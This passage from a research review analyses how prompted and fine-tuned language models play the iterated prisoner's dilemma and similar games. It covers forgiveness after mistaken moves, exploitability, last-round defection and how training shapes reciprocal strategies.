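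Changes to the description of the game had milder effects. The models played much the same way when sentences replaced the payoff table. Their choices became closer to random when the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, or named the prisoner's dilemma without giving any payoffs. Even then, the selfish model tended to defect and the morally trained ones tended to cooperate.

Training also affected answers to prompts that contained no dilemma. Tennant and colleagues asked the models to choose between “action3” and “action4” in a game with another agent, without giving payoffs. Most of the trained models answered with one of the two labels more than 80 per cent of the time, although asking what the game was would have been reasonable. The penalty-trained model usually chose “action3”, perhaps because it associated that label with cooperation or because it picked the lower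 number.

When the prompt also included the partner's last move, some models copied cooperation more often than chance and others copied defection more often than chance, but none did both. A model that had learned reciprocity in general should have copied both moves, so these results look more like a preference for one label. The self-interested training also carried over, since the selfish model tended to answer the partner's supposed cooperation with supposed defection.

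### Comparing prompted and trained models

Prompted and trained models have shown different weaknesses. Experiments by Akata and colleagues and by Affonso showed that large prompted models generally cope with new labels. The trained Gemma model could not cope with a simple swap, though this may be because of its size. A developer could probably reduce the problem by randomising the labels and the order of the payoff table during training.

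Prompted models reciprocate least reliably when the wording suggests a goal or a character, and training may help. Tennant and colleagues' morally trained Gemma models cooperated even though the prompt asked which action would “achieve the highest possible score in points”. A similar phrase made three of Pal and colleagues' five models defect. However, the Gemma models had seen their phrase throughout training and had learned that it didn't predict the reward. They might still defect when given a phrase they had never seen, such as “Think about winning”, or a persona laid out as a list.

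A developer who keeps a copy of a model's weights is protected from a provider's updates, whether or not the developer has fine-tuned them. Anyone who downloads Llama 3.3 70B and prompts it can keep the same version indefinitely, whereas a fine-tuned version of a hosted model such as GPT-4o still depends on its provider. Developers who rely on fine-tuning also have to repeat the training when they move to a better base model, and the new model may not learn the same strategy.

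A fair comparison would test the same model under the same changes before and after training. Tennant and colleagues did something close to this when they tested Gemma without fine-tuning, both with its ordinary prompt and with an added description of a moral value. The untrained model rarely gave a legal answer to the structured prompt, even with the added description, so there was no strategy to compare. It gave legal answers more often to the story about the flatmates.

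Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct would be a better candidate, since Piche and colleagues have already trained it to play something like tit-for-tat, and it could play their games before training. Researchers should test the original and trained versions with swapped labels, a reversed payoff table, the three persona layouts, and Pal and colleagues' nine sentences and changes to the payoffs and stopping probability. They should record cooperation after each possible outcome as well as overall.

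## What happens after a mistaken or misread defection

Two reciprocators that cooperate reliably can still end up retaliating against each other if one defects by accident or wrongly believes the other did. Whether they recover depends on how each responds to a defection. Most evidence on this for language models comes from calculation, because few experiments have added mistakes to the game.

### Trembles and misperceptions

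A tremble is a wrong move that both players see, such as when a model sampled at temperature 1 outputs an unlikely letter. A misperception is a correct move that the partner misreads. Language models can also misread moves, since they made some errors when Fontana and colleagues quizzed them about the game.

After a tremble, in which a player defects by mistake, that player's record includes the defection that explains its partner's retaliation. After a misperception, in which the partner misreads cooperation as defection, the player's record shows only mutual cooperation, so the retaliation looks unprovoked. A strategy that accepts retaliation for one's own defections therefore helps only with trembles. GPT-5 usually accepted such retaliation when Pal and colleagues showed it two rounds of history, so it could stop a chain of retaliation after its own tremble. If its partner had misread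 a cooperative move, the history would show no defection by GPT-5, and GPT-5 would retaliate.

If both players see every move correctly, tit-for-tat's long-run average payoff equals its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that this equality generally fails when players can misread moves. A tit-for-tat player that mistakes a defection for cooperation will cooperate again, and the opponent can exploit it twice in a row.

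It is hard to say how often language models make execution errors. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared models' play with the nearest standard strategy and found that the models departed from it in 7 to 21 per cent of rounds, which it treats as equivalent to execution errors. But Pal and colleagues' models made 300 moves in fifteen ten-round games without defecting, when even the lowest of those rates would predict about 22 defections. The two studies used different models and prompts, but many of the departures may be moves from strategies that the first study didn't include in its comparison.

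### One mistake between two copies of a strategy

The table shows the moves of two copies of the same strategy that cooperated until player A defected by mistake in round 1. A's move comes first in each pair.

| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long-run average with rare trembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 2.25 |
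| Forgiver | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 2.75 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 3 |

Two players using win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation in round 3 after A defects by mistake in round 1. B earns 0 in round 1 and switches to defection, while A earns 5 and keeps defecting. Both earn 1 in round 2, so both switch back to cooperation. Over the two rounds, A gets 6 points, the same as if both had cooperated, while B, which made no mistake, gets 1 instead of 6.

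The long-run averages depend on how easily a further mistake moves the pair from one pattern of play to another. Suppose each player has a small probability ε of making the opposite of its intended move in every round.

- Two grim-trigger players stop cooperating after one mistake. In the one-round form of the strategy, they start again only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which has probability ε². The rarer errors are, the smaller the share of time they spend cooperating, and their average approaches 1.
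- Two tit-for-tat players leave mutual cooperation when either trembles, and begin to alternate. During the alternation, a tremble by the player due to defect restores mutual cooperation, while a tremble by the player due to cooperate leads to mutual defection. One more tremble then restarts the alternation. The pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection, so the average is 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25.
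- Two Forgivers also alternate, but either player's next tremble repairs the damage. It leads either straight to mutual cooperation or to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate. They start and stop alternating at the same rate, so they average (3 + 2.5)/2 = 2.75.
- Two win-stay, lose-shift players need no second mistake. They spend almost all their time cooperating and average close to 3.

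If B misreads a cooperative move in round 1, the same patterns begin a round later, with B defecting first. The long-run averages for rare misperceptions are also the same, except for Forgiver. Two alternating Forgivers return to cooperation only if the player who has just been exploited misreads the defection as cooperation. The other player will cooperate next whether or not it misreads a move. The pair therefore takes twice as long to recover as with trembles and spends two thirds of its time alternating, which gives an average of (3 + 2 × 2.5)/3, or about 2.67.

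The ranking also depends on both players moving at once. Zagorsky and colleagues found that when players take turns, Forgiver corrects errors but tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do not. Agents that take turns making offers may be closer to that game, so a developer needs to know the order of play before choosing a strategy from the table.

### How generous tit-for-tat can safely be

Generous tit-for-tat repairs mistakes by cooperating after a defection with probability *q*. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone. In a long game, no opponent gains by defecting as long as

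*q* ≤ min[1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)].

The first term makes a single defection unprofitable, and the second makes defecting in every round unprofitable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is again one third.

If cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*, both terms of the formula equal 1 − *c*/*b*. This limit appears in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026). Axelrod's payoffs don't fit this form, because defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

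A player can keep *q*, the chance of forgiving a defection, well below the limit and still get most of the benefit of generosity. After a tremble, two generous players take turns defecting until the one who has just been exploited forgives. This takes 1/*q* rounds on average, or three rounds when *q* is one third and ten when it is one tenth. If each player trembles in 1 per cent of rounds, a pair averages 2.97 points with *q* at one third, 2.91 with *q* at one tenth and 2.25 with no generosity.

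### Applying this to prompted and trained models

The results in the next table are calculated from the five probabilities that Pal and colleagues measured for each model. The calculation pairs each model with a copy of itself and adds trembles.

| Model | Average rounds until both cooperate again | Average points with 1% trembles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 2.96 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 2.94 |
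| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 2.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Needs another tremble | 2.74 |
| GPT-4o | Needs both to tremble at once | 1.04 |

The middle column counts from the mistake and assumes no further errors unless otherwise noted. Two players who always intended to cooperate would average 2.99, so Llama and GPT-5 lose very little. Llama recovers by forgiving about a quarter of defections. GPT-5 recovers because it sometimes keeps defecting after exploiting its partner. This leads to mutual defection, after which both players cooperate.

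Claude comes fourth when there are errors, although it won most of Pal and colleagues' error-free tournaments by recovering well from Gemini's opening defections. But when Claude plays a copy of itself, both players retaliate and return to cooperation at the wrong moments.

When two different models play each other, a mistake can be worse for one of them. If either Claude or GPT-4o defects once by mistake, GPT-4o's strategy is to defect from then on. Claude then averages half a point a round and GPT-4o averages 3, the same scores that Forgiver and a persistent defector get when they play each other.

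These results take the measured probabilities literally, which is risky where a model's answers were split, as Llama's and GPT-5's were. The models would also normally see more than one round. When shown two rounds, Llama was willing to cooperate unless its partner had exploited it twice in a row, so it would tolerate a single mistake and recover even faster than the table suggests.

The model that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment appears to play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Two exact tit-for-tat players would fall to an average of 2.25 points per round in a long game with occasional errors, but the model's games last only ten rounds. If one player defected by mistake in round 2 and nobody erred again, the pair would average 2.55 over the whole game. One account of the training also describes grim-like play in another game, and two grim-trigger players would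 average 1.35 after the same mistake.

In self-play, the trained model averaged 2.96. If it played exact tit-for-tat, a tremble rate of about 0.7 per cent per move would explain the 0.04 shortfall from 3. A more forgiving strategy with more trembles could produce the same average, so the score doesn't show how the model handles mistakes.

Among Tennant and colleagues' models, the one trained on joint payoff should handle a mistaken or misread defection best, but only because it never retaliates. The model trained with a penalty for betraying a cooperator mostly defected after its opponent defected and cooperated otherwise, so two copies would probably keep taking turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do.

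### Telling GPT-4 that its partner may err

GPT-4 resumed cooperation in round 3 because the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Akata and colleagues took the idea for this prompt from Fudenberg and colleagues, who found that people forgive more readily when they know that others can err. GPT-4's partner was still the program that defects only in round 1.

GPT-4 thus cooperated after a round in which it had defected and its partner had cooperated. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both defect after such a round, while tit-for-tat and Forgiver cooperate. The program never produced a round of mutual defection, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 was closer to tit-for-tat or Forgiver. Either would be an improvement on grim trigger, but two copies of GPT-4 playing either strategy would still take turns defecting after a tremble. The added sentence got GPT-4 to return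 to cooperation with a partner who was already cooperating, which is easier than getting out of mutual retaliation.

In another version of the prompt, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. So knowing that its partner would cooperate again was not enough to make GPT-4 forgive. The prompt that mentioned mistakes may have worked because it suggested that the defection was an accident, or because it made GPT-4 less sure that the partner would keep cooperating.

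*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a second staged test, in a game where each agent chooses a quantity and earns less profit as the other's quantity rises. One agent held its quantity at the cooperative level of 3.75 until the experimenters raised its opponent's to 5.625. The agent retaliated by producing 5, then went back to 3.75 when the opponent cut its quantity to 2.5.

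The paper calls the cut an apology, and it was a generous one, since 2.5 is well below the cooperative level of 3.75. An opponent that defected by mistake and then simply returned to 3.75 would have been a harder test of forgiveness. The opponent also didn't respond to the agent's retaliation, so the experiment couldn't produce the alternating retaliation that makes mistakes so damaging for tit-for-tat.

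Neither experiment involved a misperception. The design in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) could produce one, because language models play a repeated stag hunt and see public, sometimes corrupted reports of one another's moves. But a player who expects others to hunt hare has good reason to hunt hare too, to avoid getting nothing. A fall in cooperation wouldn't necessarily be retaliation, so a similar experiment with the prisoner's dilemma would be more informative here.

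### Strategies that models wrote for noisy games

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied repeated random errors by asking ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for whole strategies, 25 each of aggressive, cooperative and neutral. They used ChatGPT-4o to turn all of them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In the noisy matches, each player had an independent 10 per cent chance of making the opposite of its chosen move.

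There were three kinds of prompt. The first described the game directly, the second also made the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation before asking the model to adapt its plan to the game. The table gives the average points per round when cooperative strategies played each other.

| Model | Prompt | Without noise | With noise |
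|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Direct | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Real-world situation | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Real-world situation | 2.64 | 2.51 |

No strategy could keep its average at 3 with so many errors. By calculation, two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89, two generous tit-for-tat players with *q* at one third would average 2.74, and two ordinary tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. Forgiver would average 2.65 and win-stay, lose-shift 2.60, although win-stay, lose-shift scores higher than Forgiver when errors are rare.

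Willis and colleagues describe the cooperative strategies as broadly tit-for-tat, but ChatGPT-4o's must have been more forgiving than that on average. Claude's did worse than tit-for-tat under two of the prompts. They infer that about half of those rounds ended in mutual defection, which is slightly too high. With a 10 per cent error rate, the two players must make different moves in at least 18 per cent of rounds, so with an average payoff of 2.07, at most about 42 per cent could have ended in mutual defection.

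Claude may have had difficulty because its strategies, unlike ChatGPT-4o's, often compared their own total score with the opponent's before choosing a move. A single accidental defection puts one player 5 points ahead. A strategy that won't cooperate while it is behind may then keep retaliating long after the accident, and further errors create new gaps in score.

Claude did much better in noisy games when the prompt began with a real-world situation. Willis and colleagues suggest that this helped it recognise that an opponent's aggression might be accidental. But the resulting strategies did less well without noise, and the cooperative, neutral and aggressive versions behaved much alike. The prompt may instead have produced looser strategies that happened to suit a noisy game.

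### Which strategies spread when there is noise

Willis and colleagues also let the strategies compete in populations of twelve agents, each assigned one of the three attitudes. For every match, each agent drew a new strategy with its assigned attitude. After each round of matches, a copy of one agent replaced another agent chosen at random, and high scorers were more likely to be copied. This continued until every agent had the same attitude. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over more often with noise than without it, under all three prompts and for both models.

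*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the original experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition, five times as many. Noise again made aggressive takeovers more common, this time in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. The table averages results across the three prompts and includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet from that experiment. All populations began with equal numbers of each attitude.

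| Model | Aggressive takeovers without noise | With noise | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% | 12 |

Zúñiga Bolívar instead measures sensitivity to noise by the fall in cooperative takeovers. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most robust of the new models, with an average fall of about 6 points, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He rightly treats the improvement as unconfirmed because the difference isn't statistically significant.

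The measure is also questionable because cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically in these studies, so a population that ends up neutral instead of cooperative has lost little. The rise in aggressive takeovers is more relevant, and it was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for its predecessor. That difference is too uncertain to show that Claude got worse, but there is no good evidence here that it improved.

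In Willis and colleagues' noisy matches, aggressive strategies took over more often than they did without noise, even though they never scored better than cooperative ones against any type of opponent. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression by making it look accidental, but even without that effect, much of the rise could come from a narrower gap in scores. Noise lowers the scores of cooperative strategies, bringing them closer to those of aggressive ones. If all three attitudes scored the same, each would take over a third of the time by chance, so narrowing the gap moves the results towards one third.

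Chance can't explain all the results for Chinese models. In *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), noise raised aggressive takeovers for Qwen3-Max under the direct prompt from 1 per cent to 44 per cent, well above one third. Without noise, its cooperative strategies had been extremely strict, cooperating with aggressive opponents in only about one round in a thousand. Such strictness protects a player from deliberate defectors but makes accidental defections more damaging. This may not fully explain the rise, because the models wrote separate strategies for games with and without noise.

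Differences between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could also come partly from how their strategies were converted into programs. Zúñiga Bolívar had each provider's model convert its own strategies in the first replication, and used GPT-5.4 Mini for all four models in the second. He writes that each provider's model converted its own strategies in the original study too, but Willis and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o for both of their models.

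Neither replication reports average payoffs in the noisy matches, so they don't show how well two cooperative strategies recover from errors. All three studies test programs that models wrote in advance, and a model choosing each move during the game might forgive more or less than the program it would write.

### What training without mistakes leaves out

Neither Piche and colleagues nor Tennant and colleagues report training or testing their models with moves flipped or misreported at random. Models make some unexpected moves during training because they sample each move from a probability distribution, but these become rarer as training concentrates the probability on one move. Two copies that cooperate without error in self-play then never face a defection, so training does not reward them for forgiving one.

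Wolfe and Plotkin's equations make this precise for simple learners. Each of their learners has a probability *p* of cooperating after its partner cooperates and a probability *q* of cooperating after a defection. The difference, *r* = *p* − *q*, measures how strongly it reciprocates. When player 1 raises its forgiveness slightly, its long-run payoff changes at the rate

(*br*₂ − *c*)(1 − *q*₂ − *p*₁*r*₂)/(1 − *r*₁*r*₂)².

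The first factor is positive if the partner reciprocates strongly enough to make up for the cost of cooperating. But if both players always return cooperation (*p*₁ = *p*₂ = 1) and both sometimes forgive defection, then *r*₂ = 1 − *q*₂ and the second factor is zero. More forgiveness makes no difference because nobody ever defects. If each player fails to return cooperation with a small probability ε, the factor becomes roughly ε(2 − *q*₂), and the learner has a reason to change.

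Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 of these learners with an error probability of 0.001. Each learner adjusted its strategy in the direction that most increased its own payoff against the whole population. The learners ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same speed, but they settled on generous tit-for-tat, with forgiveness just below the safe limit, when their speeds varied widely.

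In both cases forgiveness first fell almost to zero. When learning speeds varied, the slow learners still reciprocated strongly at that point, so the others gained by cooperating. Forgiveness then rose until *br*₂ was close to *c* and further generosity brought no gain. Self-interested learning can therefore produce forgiveness if errors occur and enough partners reciprocate. However, these learners calculate exactly how best to adjust their strategies, while a language model has to estimate this from a limited number of games.

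Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained small neural networks and other simple programs with and without noise. Despite the title, they used evolutionary methods and a related search procedure instead of the gradient updates used for language models. They then ran tournaments of 176 strategies, including some in which 5 per cent of moves were flipped. In these noisy tournaments, a strategy people designed for noise came first, followed by two trained with noise and three trained without it.

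Training with noise only slightly lowered scores in error-free tournaments. One type of program averaged 2.95 points a round after ordinary training and 2.92 after training with noise, while a small neural network averaged 2.91 and 2.86. However, another strategy trained with noise did worse than several that weren't.

Training against varied opponents can also produce some forgiveness without added errors. One of Harper and colleagues' memory-one strategies, trained without noise, learned to cooperate after 52 per cent of the defections that exploited it, well above the safe limit of one third for generous tit-for-tat. But it also learned to keep defecting after exploiting a partner, and it rarely cooperates after mutual defection. By calculation, two copies would need about 100 rounds to recover from one accidental defection, so forgiving a partner isn't enough if a player doesn't return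 to cooperation after its own defection.

For language models, how much adding noise helps depends on how training assigns credit. Tennant and colleagues probably based each update only on the reward from the current round. Forgiving a mistake loses points in that round and gains them only later, so a model trained on its own payoff plus the penalty would still learn to retaliate, however many errors occurred during training.

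Piche and colleagues count later rewards, which can make forgiveness worthwhile. In an endless game with their discount factor of 0.9, forgiving a tit-for-tat partner's mistaken defection yields 30 points, while retaliating yields about 26 because the two players then take turns defecting. The added term in Advantage Alignment may have the opposite effect, since it favours harming the partner after the agent has done badly. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by flipping a few moves during self-play and measuring how quickly the trained model returns to cooperation. Misreported moves need a separate test, because a model that learns to accept punishment for its own mistakes may still retaliate when it has no record of a defection that would explain the punishment.

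## What an opponent can gain through its moves

A player that forgives defections can recover from accidental ones, but it also lets some deliberate ones go unpunished. We can judge whether a strategy is too forgiving by checking whether any opponent could score more against it than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation gives under Axelrod's payoffs.

### Equilibria, partners and rivals

Pal and colleagues sort strategies into overlapping classes by what an opponent can gain against them. A strategy counts as a Nash equilibrium if no opponent earns more against it than the strategy earns against a copy of itself. Partners are the equilibria that cooperate fully with copies of themselves, and rivals are strategies that never earn less than their opponents.

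Always defecting is both a Nash equilibrium strategy and a rival. Nobody can exploit it, but two players who use it earn only 1 point each. Grim trigger is a partner, and in an endless game it is also a rival, because a defector gets ahead of it in only one round, which doesn't change the average over endless rounds.

To test a strategy with a one-round memory, researchers need to try only 32 opponents. Pal and colleagues rely on a theorem by Levínský and colleagues, which implies that if any opponent can gain against such a strategy, then so can one of the 32 opponents that have a one-round memory and never randomise. For a strategy with a two-round memory, the number of opponents to try is about 2.1 million. When a strategy failed, Pal and colleagues also drew a million random opponents with a one-round memory and counted how many earned more against the strategy than it earns against its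 own copy.

### Forgiver, grim trigger and Llama against a persistent defector

Against Forgiver, a persistent defector alternately earns 5 points and 1 point, which matches the payoff from mutual cooperation only if the game never ends. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, two rounds of defection are worth 5 + δ points and two rounds of cooperation are worth 3 + 3δ, so defecting earns more whenever δ is below 1.

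The table gives average points per round, calculated from the strategies' probabilities. The persistent defector's average comes first. The last column uses Llama 3.3 70B's answers when the prompt didn't mention a stopping probability.

| Chance of stopping after each round | Against Forgiver | Against grim trigger | Against Llama's generous strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.72, 0.57 |
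| 1% | 3.01, 0.50 | 1.04, 0.99 | 2.74, 0.56 |
| 10% | 3.11, 0.47 | 1.40, 0.90 | 2.90, 0.52 |
| 20% | 3.22, 0.44 | 1.80, 0.80 | 3.09, 0.48 |
| 50% | 3.67, 0.33 | 3.00, 0.50 | 3.71, 0.32 |

With a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, the game lasts 100 rounds on average. A persistent defector then scores about 301 points on average against Forgiver, compared with 300 for cooperating. Forgiver averages about 50 points instead of 300. A self-interested opponent therefore has almost no reason to defect, but a careless or hostile one can greatly reduce Forgiver's score without lowering its own. The equilibrium test doesn't detect this harm because it measures only the opponent's gain.

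An opponent gains from Forgiver if its probability of defecting again while Forgiver is retaliating is above 3 − 2/δ, where δ is the chance that the game continues after each round. This threshold is 98 per cent when the chance of stopping is 1 per cent, 78 per cent when it is 10 per cent and 50 per cent when it is 20 per cent. About 2, 22 and 50 per cent of opponents with random probabilities should therefore gain, and Pal and colleagues found almost exactly these shares for Claude Sonnet 4, which plays Forgiver. When the chance of stopping is 50 per cent, every defection benefits the opponent.

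Even in an endless game, making Forgiver any more generous lets some opponents gain by exploiting it. When Pal and colleagues added "Think about fair outcomes" to the prompt, GPT-5 played Forgiver except that it excused one exploitation in 50. About 6 per cent of random opponents could earn more than 3 points a round against this strategy.

Grim trigger is much safer, since an opponent gains by defecting against it only if the chance of stopping is above 50 per cent. GPT-4o played grim trigger under the standard prompt, but when the prompt stated a 50 per cent chance of stopping, it sometimes cooperated after mutual defection, so an opponent could gain by defecting.

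Llama's generous strategy deters defection in long games. The easiest way to exploit it in shorter games is to defect once and then return to cooperation, since Llama still cooperates after about a quarter of such defections. By calculation, this gains more than constant cooperation when the chance of stopping after each round is above about 11.5 per cent, or fewer than about nine rounds on average. This agrees with Pal and colleagues, who found that the strategy is an equilibrium when the chance of stopping is 10 per cent, but that every random opponent beats it at 20 per cent.

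Llama was generous when it had no information about the length of the game, but switched to grim trigger when the prompt stated a stopping probability. GPT-5 became easier to exploit when the stated probability was 20 per cent. The share of random opponents that could gain rose from 23 per cent without that information to 34 per cent with it.

A strategy can pass the equilibrium test and still protect its player poorly. Llama's strategy passes in an endless game, yet it averages only 0.57 points against a persistent defector, barely more than Forgiver. Of the five strategies that Pal and colleagues elicited with their standard prompt, only GPT-4o's both deters defection and earns close to 1 point a round against an opponent that defects anyway. It does this because it never forgives, which also makes it the worst of the five at recovering from mistakes.

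### How the displayed history changes the result

The results for Claude and Llama are reversed when the prompt shows two previous rounds instead of one. Claude then retaliates for an extra round, so a persistent defector gets 5, 1 and 1 points in turn, an average of 2.33, while Claude averages 0.67. By calculation, no opponent gains by defecting against Claude's answers to this prompt if the game lasts at least three rounds on average. With the one-round prompt, an opponent can gain by defecting against Claude if there is any chance that the game will stop.

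Llama becomes too generous. It resumes cooperation after one round of retaliation and cooperates again after the next defection, so a persistent defector gets 1, 5 and 5 points in successive rounds. The defector averages 3.67 points per round and Llama averages 0.33.

In this version, Pal and colleagues classify Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 as partners, while the strategies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama are not even equilibria. A developer who changes how much history an agent sees may therefore make the agent easier or harder to exploit, even with the same model and instructions. Tests should use the same history format as the deployed agent.

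### The known last round

In the ten-round games of known length, GPT-5 defected in the last round, while Pal and colleagues' other four models cooperated to the end. GPT-5 scored 32 points against each of them and its partner scored 27, whereas unbroken cooperation would have given both 30. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 28 each. Over its five games GPT-5 averaged 31.2 points, and each of the other models averaged 29.4. Last-round defection raised GPT-5's score against models that kept cooperating, but if all the models did it, each would score less than with unbroken cooperation.

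GPT-5's defection in round ten also gives an opponent that expects it a reason to defect earlier. If the opponent defects in round nine, while GPT-5 is still cooperating, and again in round ten, it gets 30 points instead of 27, and GPT-5 gets 25 instead of 32. None of the models in the experiment tried this.

Among the newer models Affonso tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57 and 59 per cent of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds in such games.

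These rates combine results from several games and a range of fixed programs, some of which always defect. A reciprocator would defect against those programs in any round, so Claude probably cooperates in more than 57 per cent of final rounds when its partner has cooperated up to that point.

With Axelrod's payoffs, a player that cooperates in the last round with a cooperative partner gives up 2 points and saves the partner 3. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 instead of 3 and loses a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual cooperation over ten rounds. The loss is at most one round's payoff, so it matters less in longer games.

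Affonso argues that only cooperation of Claude's kind is robust to endgame exploitation. This is true for Claude's partner, who can rely on Claude to the end, but not for Claude's user, because an opponent can exploit Claude in the last round. Gemini's user takes the extra 2 points from a trusting partner, but risks an earlier breakdown of cooperation with a partner that has learned what to expect. The fixed programs in this study couldn't learn this, so the experiment showed the benefit of Gemini's pattern without its main drawback.

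The model that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment also seems to cooperate to the end. All its training games lasted ten rounds, so it could have learned to defect in the tenth. But two copies that did so could average at most 2.8 points a round, and the trained model averaged 2.96 in self-play. One likely reason is that the added term in its training objective rewards helping a partner that has cooperated, even when the partner has no rounds left to return the favour. An opponent that cooperated nine times and then defected would average 3.2 points, so this model can also be exploited a little in a game of known length.

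### Trained, prompted and fixed players compared

Piche and colleagues provide the one direct comparison of trained and prompted reciprocators. Both were based on the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and played the same three ten-round games. The trained agent played against a copy of itself, an unconditional cooperator and a persistent defector. In the prisoner's dilemma and Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the defector were simple programs. Trust-and-Split involves messages, so in that game the cooperator was a version of Qwen trained on joint payoff, and the defector was a version trained on its own payoff.

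The table gives average points per round, with the first-named player's points first. A single figure applies to both players. Most of the trained agent's results come from eight training runs. Its prisoner's dilemma results against the two fixed programs are calculated by assuming it plays exact tit-for-tat.

| Players | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 3 | 127.5 | 49.9 |
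| Two defectors | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and defector | 0, 5 | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two trained agents | 2.96 | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Trained agent and defector | 0.9, 1.4 | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Trained agent and cooperator | 3, 3 | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Model prompted to play tit-for-tat | Behaves much like tit-for-tat | No robust cooperation | No robust cooperation |

The trained agent gives defectors very little. In Trust-and-Split it earns 26.2 points against a defector, only 1.3 less than it would have earned by always being greedy. Most of the defector's gain probably comes from the first round, when the trained agent cooperates. If the trained agent divided the coins cooperatively once and claimed all of them in the other nine rounds, the defector would average 30.0 points, which matches the observed figure. Any strategy that never defects first has to accept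 this first-round loss against a defector.

An opponent also does better by cooperating with the trained agent than by defecting against it. In Trust-and-Split, a defector earns 30.0 against it, an unconditional cooperator 37.1 and a second trained agent 41.6. The order is the same in Split No-Comm.

The agent trained on joint payoff has no such protection. In Trust-and-Split, a defector earns 50.6 points a round against it, while the agent earns 17.5. Two cooperators earn 49.9 each, so the defector gains only about 0.7 points by defecting, but the agent loses more than 32. As with Forgiver, measuring only the opponent's gain would miss nearly all of the harm.

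Piche and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that a simple defector might not expose. They froze the trained agent and trained a new copy of Qwen against it in Trust-and-Split, rewarding the copy only for its own points. The copy learned to cooperate. This is a harder test than playing a fixed program, because the opponent can adapt to the agent, but it is weaker than the exhaustive check on memory-one strategies, because a learner can miss a profitable strategy.

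For the prompted version, Piche and colleagues told the untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. This gave the model more help than most prompting experiments do, since it didn't have to come up with reciprocity by itself. The instructions were enough in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two more complex games.

The richer games probably require too much calculation for a model of this size. In the prisoner's dilemma, it only has to copy a letter from the previous round. In Split No-Comm, it has to look up what each item was worth to each player in the previous round, decide whether the partner's claims were cooperative, and then work out its own claims from the new values. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a defection to the partner. A larger model might manage every step from the same prompt, so the result shows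 that training has an advantage for this small model, but it may not apply to prompted models in general.

### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

The trained agent earns more than an unconditional cooperator in both of the richer games. Piche and colleagues describe this as partial exploitation. That seems to conflict with calling the agent reciprocal, since a reciprocator cooperates with a partner who cooperates.

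Part of the gap comes from failed training runs. In each of these games, the averages include two runs out of eight that produced greedy agents. If those two did as well against cooperators as ordinary defectors do, the other six agents in Trust-and-Split would have averaged about 43 points and their cooperative partners about 44, so the successful runs may not have exploited anyone. In Split No-Comm, the same adjustment leaves the successful agents with about 131 points and the cooperators with about 114, so some of the gap remains.

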